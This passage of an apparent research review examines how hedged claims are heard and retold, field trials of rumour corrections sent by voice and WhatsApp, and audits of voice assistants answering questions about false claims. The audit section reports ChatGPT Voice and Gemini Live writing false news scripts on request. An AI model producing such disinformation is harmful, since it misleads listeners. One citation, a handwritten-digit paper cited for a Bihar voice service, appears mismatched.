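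| Language | Average lowest | Average highest | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39% | 61% | 23 points |
| Hindi | 39% | 68% | 29 points |
| Italian | 47% | 69% | 22 points |
| Japanese | 34% | 60% | 26 points |

Italian and Hindi speakers gave the weakest expressions higher probabilities than most other groups did, while Japanese speakers gave the strongest ones lower probabilities. A phrase meant to express serious doubt might therefore sound more confident to an Italian caller than to an English one.

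Two features of the method make the size of these differences uncertain. A model wrote the expressions separately in each language, so the Italian ones may simply have been stronger. The researchers also excluded as inattentive anyone who gave a supposedly weak expression a high probability, or a strong one a low probability. This removed three of the ten Hindi readers and two of the ten Chinese readers. Some may have been careless, but others may have understood the expressions differently, which is what the study was trying to measure.

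Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, and showed them the beginnings of answers to hard geography questions, half in English and half in the other language. Participants chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. They were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese, apparently because hedges are so common there that they convey less doubt.

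Rathi and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o's strongly worded answers posed a greater risk in Japanese than in English, about 12% compared with 7%, even though the model hedged more in Japanese. They calculated the risk by multiplying the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong by the share of such answers that people relied on.

The two studies seem to disagree about Japanese, since readers in the first found strong expressions less confident and participants in the second relied on them more. But someone can think a speaker sounds only fairly sure and still act on the answer, particularly if everyone speaks that way in that language. An operator should therefore ask listeners both how sure the assistant sounded and what they would do.

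Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely even more on answers with no expression of confidence than on strongly worded ones. If the assistant leaves out the hedge and says "the borehole is clean", callers may take that as more certain than any other wording.

Neither study included an African language, and both used written text. The operator of a phone line in Hausa or Swahili can't assume that the translation of "probably" expresses as much certainty as the English word. The operator would have to play the phrases over a phone to speakers of the language and ask how certain each one sounds.

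### What happens when people pass it on

The last step has some of the strongest evidence, which comes from experiments on speech. In *Lost in Transmission* (2024), Graeber, Noy and Roth had people listen to economic forecasts and pass them on by voice message. They extended the work in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (2025).

In the main experiment, 540 Americans heard two forecasts, each a little over a minute long, one about house prices in an unnamed city and the other about the revenue of an unnamed shop chain. The researchers varied whether each forecast predicted a rise or a fall and how reliable it sounded. In some recordings, they changed only words such as "definitely" and "possibly". In others, the speaker also gave better or worse evidence and credentials and spoke more or less fluently. Participants then recorded their own versions, with a chance of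 a $20 bonus for changing listeners' beliefs as the original would. Another 1,510 people heard either an original or a retelling.

Between 87% and 95% of the retellings included the direction of the forecast, depending on who coded them, but only 30% to 45% gave any sign of how reliable it was. The effect on listeners was more pronounced. The table shows how many standard deviations apart their beliefs were after they heard contrasting versions.

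| Contrast | Heard the original | Heard a retelling | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a rise or a fall | 1.37 | 0.88 | about a third |
| Reliable or unreliable forecast | 1.18 | 0.12 | about 90% |

Retelling made reliable forecasts seem less reliable and unreliable ones seem more reliable. People who heard the originals changed their own predictions about twice as much after a reliable forecast as after an unreliable one, but people who heard retellings changed theirs by about the same amount after either. If this carries over to the borehole, people will find the health office's test result less convincing as neighbours repeat it, and a stranger's guess more convincing.

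The retellings contained many "ums" and pauses, but these were no more common when the original was unreliable, and they did not affect how reliable listeners thought the original was. An assistant's synthetic hesitation would probably be lost in the same way, since the neighbours would only know about it if the trader put it into words.

Money, effort and memory explain little of the loss of reliability information. Participants thought that passing on the reliability mattered about as much for their bonus as passing on the forecast itself. When another group could choose which of the two to be paid for, 62% chose reliability. People who had recorded messages later remembered how reliable the original was as accurately as listeners who had just heard it. Even the longest tenth of the messages mentioned reliability less than 30% of the time, so brevity doesn't explain the loss either. The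 researchers conclude that reliability doesn't come to mind while people are talking.

A further experiment tested this with a reminder, in large red letters on the recording page, to pass on both the forecast and its reliability. The loss of information about reliability fell to 39%, compared with 65% when participants had the same incentive but no reminder. But the loss of the forecast itself rose from 40% to 53%, perhaps because people had less attention left for it. The trader won't have a reminder on screen when a neighbour asks about the water that evening. An assistant could end the call with "if you tell anyone, say that the water hasn't been tested", but nobody knows whether a spoken reminder would still work by then.

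The latest version of *The transmission of reliable and unreliable information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2026) reports that, across the various incentive schemes, retelling loses more than twice as much information about a claim's reliability as about the claim itself. It also reports that retelling substantially reduces the quality of later decisions.

### Retelling in a laboratory and in a market

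Allport and Postman's picture experiments showed that the content of a story shrinks as people retell it. Graeber and colleagues separated the content from the reasons for believing it and showed that the reasons are lost first. A story could therefore be passed along a whole street with its main point intact but without who said it or how they knew.

Graeber and colleagues studied only one retelling, whereas Allport and Postman studied several in a row. If each retelling lost a third of the contrast between forecasts and 90% of the contrast in reliability, about 30% of the first and 0.1% of the second would remain after three retellings. The rate of loss may not stay constant, though, because a third person who hears only "the water is bad" has no hedge to drop and may add one out of doubt.

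Shibutani's objection that such experiments leave out discussion also applies to the voice messages, because listeners could not question the speaker. In a market, a neighbour can ask "who told you that?" or "are they sure?", and the trader probably remembers and can answer.

Discussion could in principle restore the missing doubt, but people hardly ever ask about it directly in ordinary conversation. Graeber and colleagues used a language model to search transcripts of 1,251 everyday conversations in Britain. It identified 70,974 questions, of which 102 were about how certain or reliable the answer was. Of the 19,863 questions about things the other person could only know second-hand, two were of this kind.

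The laboratory figures may overstate the loss for a frightening local rumour, because people who think their water may be poisoned have more reason to check what they hear than people chatting at home in Britain. Shibutani's soldiers in the South Pacific did check reports when their lives depended on it. The figures may also understate the loss, since the participants had just heard the recording, were trying to be faithful and could earn money for it. The trader may be upset, in a hurry or keen to persuade the neighbours. No experiment has measured which of these influences is stronger.

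### Wordings that might survive

Graeber and colleagues also tested whether numbers are lost less often than hedges when a forecast is retold, using 181 new speakers and 834 new listeners. The forecasts now included a figure, such as a fall of 8%, and a statement that the speaker was more than 90% or only 10% confident. About half of the retellings mentioned reliability, up from roughly a third, but only a quarter repeated the confidence figure.

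When the originals included numbers, listeners to the retellings still lost 89% of the difference in perceived reliability, while the loss of the forecast fell to 13%. The numbers had widened the reliability gap between the originals from 30 points to 44. On these figures, roughly 5 points of the gap survived retelling with numbers and 3 without. Numbers therefore helped preserve the forecast much more than they helped preserve how reliable it sounded.

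A natural frequency expresses a probability as a count of cases, such as "two of the last ten borehole warnings were true". It may be easier to picture than "20%", and the listener also learns what sort of case the figure comes from. But the count has to come from real records, because an assistant that turned an invented figure into a count would make a guess sound like recorded data.

The assistant could also say what would settle the matter. The table compares the four for a borehole that is probably clean.

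| Wording | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal hedge | "It's probably clean" | Short and natural | People hear it differently, and it drops out easily in retelling |
| Spoken number | "There's an 80% chance that it's clean" | Separates strong claims from weak ones clearly | Models state percentages badly, and few people repeat them |
| Natural frequency | "Two of the last ten warnings like this were true" | Shows where the figure comes from | Needs records, and these experiments did not test it |
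| What would settle it | "The health office will test it on Thursday" | Gives people a fact to repeat and a date to wait for | Untested, and only works if a test is really planned |

The last wording might survive better for two reasons. Graeber and colleagues found that expressions of reliability in the British conversations were about 40% more similar to one another than the claims were. They suggest that "maybe" and "I'm quite sure" are hard to recall because people hear them attached to all kinds of claims, while each claim has its own details. "The health office will test it on Thursday" has such details. It also presents the lack of evidence as news, so the neighbours may treat it as part of the story instead of a comment on it.

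An operator can check any wording on paper by deleting the part that people are most likely to drop when they repeat it. "The borehole is probably clean" becomes "the borehole is clean", and "I found no reports of cholera" becomes "there's no cholera". Either change could kill someone. "Boil your water until the health office has tested the borehole" becomes "boil your water", which makes the neighbours burn more fuel but leaves them safe.

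The shortened advice could still cause trouble, because neighbours who hear only "boil your water" may conclude that somebody has found cholera and go to the river instead. The assistant could add "and don't switch to the river", but people would then have one more thing to remember. If Thursday passes without a test, people will still be repeating the date on Friday, and some may take the lack of news to mean that the water is clean.

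## Field trials of corrections sent by voice

Suppose the health office tests the borehole on Thursday and finds no cholera. The assistant can now correct the rumour as a known-false claim, but callers may not believe the correction, or may act on the rumour anyway. Researchers have run randomised trials of corrections in places where rumours spread by phone and conversation, mostly using messages and recordings that people wrote and performed. Such trials are uncommon. According to *New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation* (2025), almost all research on correcting misinformation uses crowdsourcing, questionnaires or laboratory simulations.

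### Six months of fact-checks in South Africa

*Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks* (Bowles, Croke and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest of these trials, in which the fact-checking organisation Africa Check sent participants in South Africa three fact-checks by WhatsApp every two weeks for six months. The researchers enrolled 8,947 people through Facebook advertisements, and 4,543 completed the final survey. Participants were 28 years old on average, about three-quarters lived in urban areas and 89% had secondary education, so they differed considerably from a trader with a basic phone.

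The researchers randomly assigned each person to a control group, which got no fact-checks, or to one of four versions:

- a text message with one sentence about each claim and a link to an article
- a short podcast of 4 to 6 minutes
- a long podcast of 6 to 8 minutes, in which two hosts explained in a lively way how they had checked each claim
- the long podcast with added empathetic language, acknowledging that fear and concern for family can lead people to believe such stories.

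Few people seek out fact-checks, so the researchers encouraged attention to them with an optional, paid monthly quiz, which they sent to 83% of the participants who received fact-checks. Participants earned 10 rand (about 62 US cents) for answering six questions and another 10 rand if they got at least four right. Everyone else, including the control group, got similar paid quizzes about popular culture. The quizzes never gave the correct answers, so participants had to find them in the fact-checks or elsewhere.

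In the final survey, people given the fact-check quizzes correctly answered about 50% of questions on recently checked claims, compared with 40% in the control group. Without the quizzes as an incentive, the fact-checks raised the score by only about 3 points. Participants clicked on just 11% of the links, so most people in the text group probably read only one sentence about each claim.

The researchers also tested whether people had become better at judging claims that Africa Check had not covered. They asked about two true and two false news stories, and about four conspiracy theories. The table compares people who received the fact-check quizzes with the control group. The last two columns are in standard deviations.

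| Version | Extra correct answers, out of 6 | Discernment on new stories | Doubt about conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Short podcast | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Long podcast | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Empathetic podcast | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Only the empathetic podcast improved discernment as much as the short texts did. Both effects are small. A randomly chosen person from either group would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 53% or 54% of the time. The text result was significant on the one-sided test the researchers had planned in advance (p = .026), but it would be borderline on the more usual two-sided test.

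In *Mercury Project Spotlight*, an interview published by EGAP, a network of governance researchers, the team suggests that the two successful versions suited different people. Those with little time would read a sentence during a break, while those who liked podcasts would keep listening only if the hosts showed empathy. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

The results do not show that writing works better than speech, because the difference in length could also explain them. The text took seconds to read, while every podcast lasted at least four minutes. The podcast groups also got a written summary of the fact-checks, though the researchers had told them that their version was a podcast. A voice assistant would normally say one or two sentences, and nobody in this trial heard a correction that short.

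### More doubt or better judgement?

Discernment improved mostly because participants believed false stories less. Bowles and colleagues report no systematic change in confidence in true ones, but they tested only two true statements. Belief that Covid-19 spreads through the mouth and nose rose slightly, while belief that alcohol weakens the body's ability to fight the disease fell by a statistically significant 0.12 points on a five-point scale. The fall occurred in the three podcast groups but not in the text group.

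One statement is not enough to prove that the podcasts made people too sceptical, but it is a reason for caution. After months of hearing from a service that stories are false, people might be less inclined to believe the next true warning about a borehole. So an operator should test callers on true rumours as well as false ones.

People in the text and empathetic podcast groups also said they shared social media content slightly less often, by about 0.1 standard deviations. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports in its summary *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa* that the same two versions reduced trust in social media other than WhatsApp by 0.15 standard deviations. No version made people check claims more often. About half of those enrolled dropped out. Dropout rates were similar in every group, so the comparison between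 groups is probably fair, but the results may not apply to people who lose interest.

### Should a correction repeat the rumour?

To correct a rumour, an assistant usually has to mention it, and two psychological effects could make that a problem. One is the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a statement more believable when it has been heard before, apparently because people mistake familiarity for truth. If the assistant says "it isn't true that the borehole has cholera", the trader hears the claim again and may later remember it better than the denial.

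The continued influence effect is the tendency to keep relying on a claim even after a credible correction. The trader might accept that the water was clean on Thursday but still blame the borehole when a child falls ill on Saturday. A common remedy is to give people another explanation to replace the old claim. If a health officer has found that the sickness near the market came from spoiled food, the assistant should say so.

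Illusory truth is a reason to leave the rumour out of a correction, while continued influence is a reason to discuss it and explain what really happened. *Debunking highly prevalent health misinformation using audio dramas delivered by WhatsApp* (Winters, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches in Freetown, Sierra Leone. Many people there believe that mosquitoes cause typhoid, or that typhoid always occurs together with malaria. In fact, typhoid comes from contaminated food and water, and confirmed cases of both diseases at once are rare.

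The researchers randomly divided 736 adults into three groups. Two groups received four episodes of an audio drama in Krio, the local common language, performed by a well-known troupe of actors, with doctors and nurses as characters. One version named the false beliefs and explained why they were wrong, while the other gave the correct information without mentioning them. The control group received two short episodes about breastfeeding. About eight weeks after the first survey, 91% of participants answered a second one.

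Each odds ratio in the table is the odds that someone in a drama group held the false belief, divided by the odds in the control group. The ratios are adjusted for age, sex, education, religion and income.

| False belief | Drama that named and rebutted it | Drama with correct information only |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes cause typhoid | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Typhoid always comes with malaria | 0.29 | 0.55 |

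If half of the control group believed that mosquitoes cause typhoid, these ratios would mean that about 22.5% of the rebuttal group believed it, and 38% of the group given only the correct information. These are large effects for a few minutes of audio, especially as 30% of participants did not receive or listen to any episode.

The evidence for the advantage of naming the false belief is weaker than the evidence for the overall benefit. The advantage was statistically significant in the adjusted comparison between the two dramas but not in the unadjusted one. Winters and colleagues also point out that the rebuttal added conflict and debate to the story, which may have made it more memorable. A phone assistant that only named the rumour and denied it would lack that conflict and debate.

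### When naming a rumour might backfire

In a separate check, the researchers found that the rebuttal had not planted the false beliefs in people who did not hold them at the start. By the end, these people were less likely than similar people in the control group to hold either belief. But 94% of all participants had already heard of "typhoid-malaria", so the trial provides little evidence about people who first learn of a rumour from its correction.

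A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let h be the share of an audience that has already heard the rumour, g the extra fall in belief among them when a correction names it, and s the share of the others who come to believe it as a result. Naming the rumour reduces belief overall when

h × g > (1 − h) × s.

In the Freetown example, g is about 15 percentage points and h is 94%, so naming the belief would have been better whatever the value of s. But if a radio station corrects the borehole rumour when only 20% of its listeners have heard it, naming it does more harm than good once s exceeds about 4%. Nobody has measured s for such a rumour. Una Hakika, the Kenyan rumour-checking service, avoided the problem by sending corrections only to villages that had reported the rumour.

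A caller who asks about the rumour has already heard it, so on present evidence the assistant can safely name a known-false claim once to that caller, as long as it also explains what is true. But the caller may repeat the answer to neighbours who haven't heard the rumour, and people often leave out the doubt when they retell something. "The health office tested the borehole and the water is clean" is therefore better to pass on than "the borehole doesn't have cholera". We can't tell from the trial how either sentence would fare when retold, because the researchers asked participants not to share the recordings.

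A correction can also undermine a useful practice. After the rebuttal drama, people were less likely to say that they slept under a bed net to prevent typhoid. This change was correct because nets do not prevent typhoid. But nets do prevent malaria, and the drama included that fact. Similarly, an assistant that tells callers "you don't need to boil the water because of cholera" should add any other reason for boiling it.

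### Corrections and support for mob violence

People may accept a correction and still want to act on the rumour, which would be dangerous if the rumour was that a man from the next village had poisoned the borehole. *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism* (Badrinathan, Chauchard and Siddiqui, 2024) studied accusations of this kind in northern India and in Punjab, Pakistan. Interviewers visited 3,300 people at home and played them three short recordings in the style of a radio or television newscast, using headphones so that relatives could not listen in. Each recording described a mob attack that followed a rumour, such as a claim that a Muslim man had kidnapped a Hindu woman or that someone had burned a Quran.

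Some recordings, chosen at random, added that journalists from several news channels had investigated and found the rumour baseless. In the kidnapping story, the reporters had interviewed police, eyewitnesses, neighbours and local leaders for a month and concluded that the couple had married for love. The correction reduced belief in all six rumours. On average, it also reduced support for the attack by 8% to 10% in India and 17% to 19% in Pakistan. People who distrusted the minority responded about as much as those who trusted it.

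The exception was an Indian rumour about transporting cow meat. People who heard the correction were less likely to believe the rumour but supported the attack just as much. This might be an example of continued influence, though Badrinathan and colleagues think the subject's political importance is a more likely reason. Some people in both countries also kept supporting violence after hearing that the victims were innocent.

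Other messages had less consistent effects. News that the police were investigating the alleged crime or had arrested the attackers did not reliably reduce support for the violence. A statement against mob justice by the former prime minister Imran Khan reduced support in Pakistan, but one by the prime minister, Narendra Modi, made no difference in India. So it would be unwise to rely on an appeal such as "please don't act against anybody" to stop an attack.

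The researchers measured these effects within minutes, and they deliberately used a strong correction. An assistant will rarely have a month-long investigation by several news organisations to cite when a villager first repeats an accusation. The trial also doesn't show what happens when the assistant can only say that there is no evidence either way.

### A test of behaviour in Zimbabwe

Asking people whether they followed health advice invites them to give the approved answer. Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020), in *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, used a list experiment to avoid this. Kubatana, a Zimbabwean civil society organisation, sent written messages about Covid-19 to its 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers over two weeks. Half of the mailing lists got each message on Monday and the rest got it on Saturday. Kubatana sent everyone a short survey on Thursday, so the Saturday lists served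 as a control group.

In the list experiment, some people saw four ordinary activities and said only how many they had done in the past three days. Others saw the same four plus a fifth, visiting friends or family during the lockdown. If the two groups averaged 2.00 and 2.37 activities, for example, about 37% of people had made such a visit, although no individual had admitted to it. The actual estimates were 37% in the control group and 7% among people who had already received the message. Knowledge also rose by 0.26 standard deviations, or about 7 percentage points in correct answers.

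A fall from 37% to 7% seems implausibly large, though the gain in knowledge is more believable. The final sample had only 864 people, response rates were 1% to 2%, and all the participants had chosen to subscribe to a human rights organisation's newsletter. The estimated fall was also similar in both weeks, although only the first week's message was about social distancing and the second week's was about fake cures. Perhaps any message about the virus reminded people to take it seriously, but chance may have exaggerated the result.

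Kubatana normally sent one WhatsApp message a week but sent three a week during the study. Four people unsubscribed, which was unusual for the organisation, and survey responses halved in the second week. If an operator corrects every local rumour, people may stop listening before an important correction arrives.

### Voice or text, friend or acquaintance

In *Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp*, Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues (2022) found that audio corrections attracted more interest and changed beliefs more than corrections in text or images. People were also more likely to forward a correction if it came from someone close to them or someone who shared their politics. Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which published an earlier report on this work, notes that the advantage of audio appeared in India and Pakistan. The team could not compare formats in Nigeria and did not know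 whether the advantage was general.

The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the South African one. Pasquetto's team measured belief in the claim being corrected. On that kind of question, the South African podcast groups did at least as well as the text group, and the empathetic podcast did best. The texts were better than the ordinary podcasts mainly at helping people judge new stories. The podcasts were also several minutes long and came from an organisation, whereas a voice note from a cousin is more personal.

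So speech appears to be at least as good as text for correcting a particular rumour, provided that people listen. But an assistant can't assume that it will get the same benefit as a relative, so it may do better to give the trader a correction that the trader is willing to pass on to relatives. Many people are reluctant to do this. Pasquetto (2020), in *Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries*, reports that people find it highly stressful to share corrections on messaging apps, and that only very motivated users do so.

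A correction between acquaintances can be simple. *I Don't Think That's True, Bro!*, an online experiment with about 5,100 people in India, found that corrections from peers substantially reduced false beliefs, including beliefs tied to group identity. Naming a source improved the effect in only a minority of cases. This helps a trader who has forgotten who tested the water, but a wrong correction could spread just as easily without a source. The assistant should still name its source, even if doing so makes the correction little more persuasive.

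### Radio, phone calls and chatbots

Evidence from radio is weaker. *Public engagement in Malawi through a health-talk radio programme 'Umoyo nkukambirana'* evaluated an interactive series on a national station, using discussions with organised listening clubs and messages sent to a free text line. The programme received 277 to 695 messages on each theme, 64% of them from men and 54% from rural areas. The evaluation reports that the series improved knowledge and dispelled misconceptions. But it had no randomly chosen control group, and people who join a listening club or text a health programme are probably more interested than most listeners.

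The first difficulty with phone calls is getting people to listen. *Use of Metric Learning for the Recognition of Handwritten Digits* (2025) describes a voice service in the Indian state of Bihar that collected phone numbers on paper forms and called people with recorded messages. Some people did not pick up, and others soon hung up. Women may also have given their husbands' numbers, so that the messages reached the wrong person. People who call a free line themselves are more willing to listen, but teaching people to use the line was much harder. In Sierra Leone, Winters and colleagues ran a side study with 60 people who had a mobile phone but no WhatsApp, too few to establish how well the dramas would work by phone.

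*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports a trial with 4,282 people from online survey panels in the United States, India and Singapore. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive a chatbot, a fixed explanation, a set of links or nothing, and tested them immediately and again about a week later without help. Talking to the chatbot did not always teach people a lasting skill. A caller may therefore need to ask again about the next rumour, so the assistant's answers need to be reliable each time.

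### Callers who ask about an unresolved claim

In most of these trials, someone had established that a claim was false, written a correction and sent it to people who had not asked for it. The market trader may listen more closely than a person who receives a podcast every fortnight, because the trader has asked. But people already convinced that the borehole is poisoned have no reason to call, so a service that only answers questions may never reach them.

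The two approaches can support each other. Every message in the South African trial invited participants to send Africa Check claims they wanted checked, and people who received the fact-checks sent more requests than the control group. The effect was greatest in the text group. Occasional short messages might likewise remind people that they can ask the assistant about a rumour.

While the borehole claim is unresolved, the assistant has nothing to correct. About a tenth of the South African fact-checks concerned claims that Africa Check rated uncertain, but Bowles and colleagues do not report the effect of those fact-checks separately. The Freetown drama that never mentioned the false beliefs is a more useful comparison. It told people to drink treated water and cook food properly, which was good advice whatever they thought about mosquitoes. Its listeners had 1.77 times the control group's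 odds of saying that they drank treated water to avoid typhoid. For the drama with the rebuttal, the figure was 2.78, but the difference between the two dramas was not statistically significant. Listeners reported their own behaviour, so some may have given the answer they thought the interviewer wanted. Still, the results support giving the advice about boiling water before anyone knows whether the rumour is true.

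It is less clear whether an assistant should copy the empathetic podcast. The hosts were people, and listeners might find "I know how worrying this is" insincere from a machine. The assistant could acknowledge the fear without claiming to share it by saying "many people would be worried about this", but it should give the advice first.

Once the test result arrives, the assistant has a real correction to give, but the people who called on Wednesday may not call again. During the first call, it could ask if they want a message when the result is known. Only people who had already heard the rumour and wanted the answer would get that message, so it would not spread the story or tire everyone else with corrections.

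## Audits and usage records of voice assistants in service

In the field trials of corrections, people researched each claim, wrote the reply and sometimes hired actors to perform it. A voice assistant has to reply within seconds. Audits, in which researchers put prepared questions to an assistant and score the replies, give some idea of how well it does this. Usage records show who calls such services and what they ask. But the audits so far have used claims already known to be false or ordinary news questions, so they are only indirect evidence of how an assistant would handle the market trader's question about the borehole.

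### Twenty false claims and three assistants

Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, tested the voice assistants ChatGPT Voice (OpenAI), Gemini Live (Google) and Alexa+ (Amazon) for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They took 20 known-false claims from NewsGuard's database, five each about health, US politics, world news and foreign disinformation, and gave each assistant three prompts about each claim. The prompts were a neutral question about whether the claim was true, a leading question that assumed it was true and asked for details, and a request, such as a propagandist might make, for a script that presented it as fact.

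Gemini repeated falsehoods in 14 of its 60 tests, ChatGPT in 13 and Alexa+ in none. These totals are a poor guide to what callers would hear, because 19 of the 27 failures came from requests for scripts. The failure rates by type of request in the table come from NewsGuard's chart, as described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*. The table gives a range for scripts because NewsGuard's article is inconsistent about which assistant failed 45% of script requests and which failed 50%.

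| Type of request | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Leading question | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Request for a false script | 45–50% | 45–50% | 0% |
| All 60 tests | 22% | 23% | 0% |

The trader's call is most like the neutral question, on which ChatGPT and Gemini each failed once in 20 tries. With so few tries, the true failure rate for each could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. Alexa+ made no mistakes on the neutral questions, but its true rate could be as high as 17%. A caller who already believes the rumour might instead ask a leading question, such as how cholera got into the borehole. ChatGPT and Gemini together failed on 6 of 40 leading questions and 2 of 40 neutral ones. One would expect more failures on leading questions, but chance could easily produce this difference.

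Health claims accounted for one of the 27 failures, and foreign disinformation accounted for 11. The low figure for health may not carry over to cholera rumours, because some of the health claims were long-standing myths that a model can answer from its training, such as the idea that the hepatitis B vaccine is unsafe. One of the disinformation claims concerned a fire in a Swiss ski town on New Year's Day, weeks before the audit appeared, and a model would need a search to recognise the claim as false. The borehole rumour is about health, but it is also new, so the results for recent news may be a better guide to how assistants would handle it.

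When asked for a script, ChatGPT and Gemini each produced a radio-style segment falsely reporting that children of Ukrainian oligarchs were among the victims of the fire. Someone could forward a segment like that as a voice note, and it would sound like a news report rather than a message from a frightened stranger.

Amazon told the auditors that Alexa+ draws on news agencies, major newspapers and more than 200 local newspapers in the United States. Blachez and colleagues suggest that access to accurate news prevents false answers. This is plausible, but they did not test Alexa+ without those sources, and they acknowledge that the companies disclose too little to explain the differences. In any case, American local newspapers are unlikely to report on a village borehole in another country.

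### How a refusal earns a perfect score

The auditors sorted replies into three groups: debunks, which identify the claim as false and give accurate information; non-responses, such as "I can't help you with that"; and replies that repeat the falsehood. They counted only the last group as failures. This standard is reasonable for script requests, since an assistant should refuse to write a fake news bulletin, but it is less suitable for a worried caller. An assistant that refused all 60 requests would have matched Alexa+'s perfect score, but the trader would still not know whether to drink the water. Alexa+ often did explain why a claim was false, though the published percentages do not show how often.

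Every claim in the audit was false, so an assistant that called every claim false would also have scored perfectly. If it did the same with 100 warnings like the one about the borehole, each with the 9.5% chance of being true calculated earlier, it would wrongly deny nine or ten real dangers. Including some true claims in the audit would have exposed this problem.

The auditors tested no unresolved claims because they drew only on a database of provably false ones, which are simple to score because the correct answer is known. A reply that calls the borehole claim unconfirmed and gives safe advice fits none of the three categories. An auditor would have to judge whether it described the available evidence accurately and whether the advice was safe.

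### Where Alexa's answers came from

In an older audit, *Auditing the Information Quality of News-Related Queries on the Alexa Voice Assistant*, Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos (2021) examined the sources of Alexa's answers. They tested an earlier version of the assistant for two weeks in autumn 2019. Each day they used a synthetic voice to ask about the 20 most popular search topics in the United States, wording the question about each topic in four ways, such as "What happened to…?" and "What is new with…?". The table shows what happened to the 1,112 questions at each stage.

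| Outcome | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa responded | 1,024 | 92% |
| Alexa also understood the topic | 777 | 70% |
| The answer was also relevant | 556 | 50% |
| The answer was relevant and accurate | 553 | 50% |
| The answer was relevant and up to date | 522 | 47% |

Alexa gave relevant answers to only half of the questions, though nearly all of those answers were accurate. It usually went wrong by failing to recognise the topic, finding nothing or answering about something else. When the auditors asked what had happened at a Popeyes restaurant after a killing there, Alexa talked about Popeye the cartoon character.

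Alexa did worst on the kind of question that people ask about rumours. When it recognised the topic, it gave relevant answers to 80% of questions that began "Can you tell me about", but only 62% of those that began "What is new". It also did worse on politics, disasters and other serious news than on sport and celebrities.

About 60% of the responses to questions that Alexa understood had no known source. Wikipedia supplied another 19%, and news organisations 1.4%. German listeners rated unsourced spoken answers about as credible as well-sourced ones, so many users may not have noticed that a source was missing. Amazon has since built Alexa+ around a language model, so these figures are out of date. Blachez and colleagues did not report how often the newer assistants named a source.

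Naming a source can also mislead listeners. Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) describes tests by the British fact-checking charity. When testers asked whether the US Food and Drug Administration had denied there was evidence for mpox, Alexa said it had and credited the Australian Associated Press, which had published an article refuting that claim. Amazon explained that its systems had taken the statement out of context. An assistant could make the same mistake with a local article that repeats the borehole rumour in its first line and refutes it in the third.

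Alexa also told the testers that Apple had removed the messaging app Telegram from its app store. This answer may have come from a 2018 article that was correct when it was published. Full Fact does not give an overall error rate, and says that many of its tests produced no wrong answer.

Alexa stopped giving most of these wrong answers within a day or so of the tests. Its false answers about the 2020 US election also changed, after The Washington Post contacted Amazon, according to the Star Tribune's *Amazon's Alexa has been claiming the 2020 election was stolen*. These corrections depended on outsiders who noticed the errors and could get the company's attention. The operator of a Hausa phone line can't count on a newspaper to test the line's answers about village water.

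Existing fact-checking software may not catch the errors either. Bispham, Sattar and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation in Third-party Voice Applications*, tested 1,612 Alexa and Google Assistant applications from outside developers whose listings referred to "facts". They found 17 instances of misinformation by reading the transcripts, and Google's fact-check service identified none of them. Seven of the eight Alexa applications that gave misinformation had opened when the researchers asked for a different one, so a listener might not know who was supplying the information.

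### When the assistant mishears the question

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

A speech recognition program's word error rate is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the speaker said. Chun and colleagues cite a rate of about 2.5% for clear recordings of people reading audiobooks and about 18% for podcasts. A 20-word question would have an average of 0.5 errors at the lower rate and 3.6 at the higher one. If errors occurred independently, about 60% of such questions would be transcribed perfectly at the lower rate, but only 2% at the higher one. In practice errors cluster, so some questions are transcribed perfectly and others are badly garbled. Both figures are for English, and the rate could well be higher for a phone call from a noisy market in a language with few training recordings.

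The average also doesn't show which words the program gets wrong. If it drops "no" from "my sister says there is no cholera in the market borehole", it has made one error in 11 words, but the sentence now means the opposite. Names are a particular problem. In a check of their method, Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos had Amazon's software speak 144 search topics and then transcribe them. It got only 77% exactly right, and turned the baseball player Dustin May into "Just in May". A mistake in the name of a market could be worse than an obvious failure, because the search might return a genuine health office notice about the wrong borehole.

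Chun and colleagues add that a speech recognition program's own confidence score does not reliably predict its errors. A simple safeguard is to read back the important words: "You're asking about cholera in the borehole at the main market. Press 1 if that's right." Pressing a key works even where it is too noisy for speech recognition. According to *FormBharo* (2026), which describes a voice agent that fills in forms over the phone in rural India, callers to early phone services preferred keys to poor speech recognition. In a 2009 comparison, though, people completed more tasks with a carefully designed speech system than with keys.

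Translation can add its own errors. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, follow a question from a bean farmer in Kenya through one such service. The service translates her question from Swahili into English, drafts an answer using a weather forecast and planting advice, and translates the answer into Swahili. This takes 5 to 8 seconds. They found it particularly difficult to get the programs to work together in languages without a standard way of writing.

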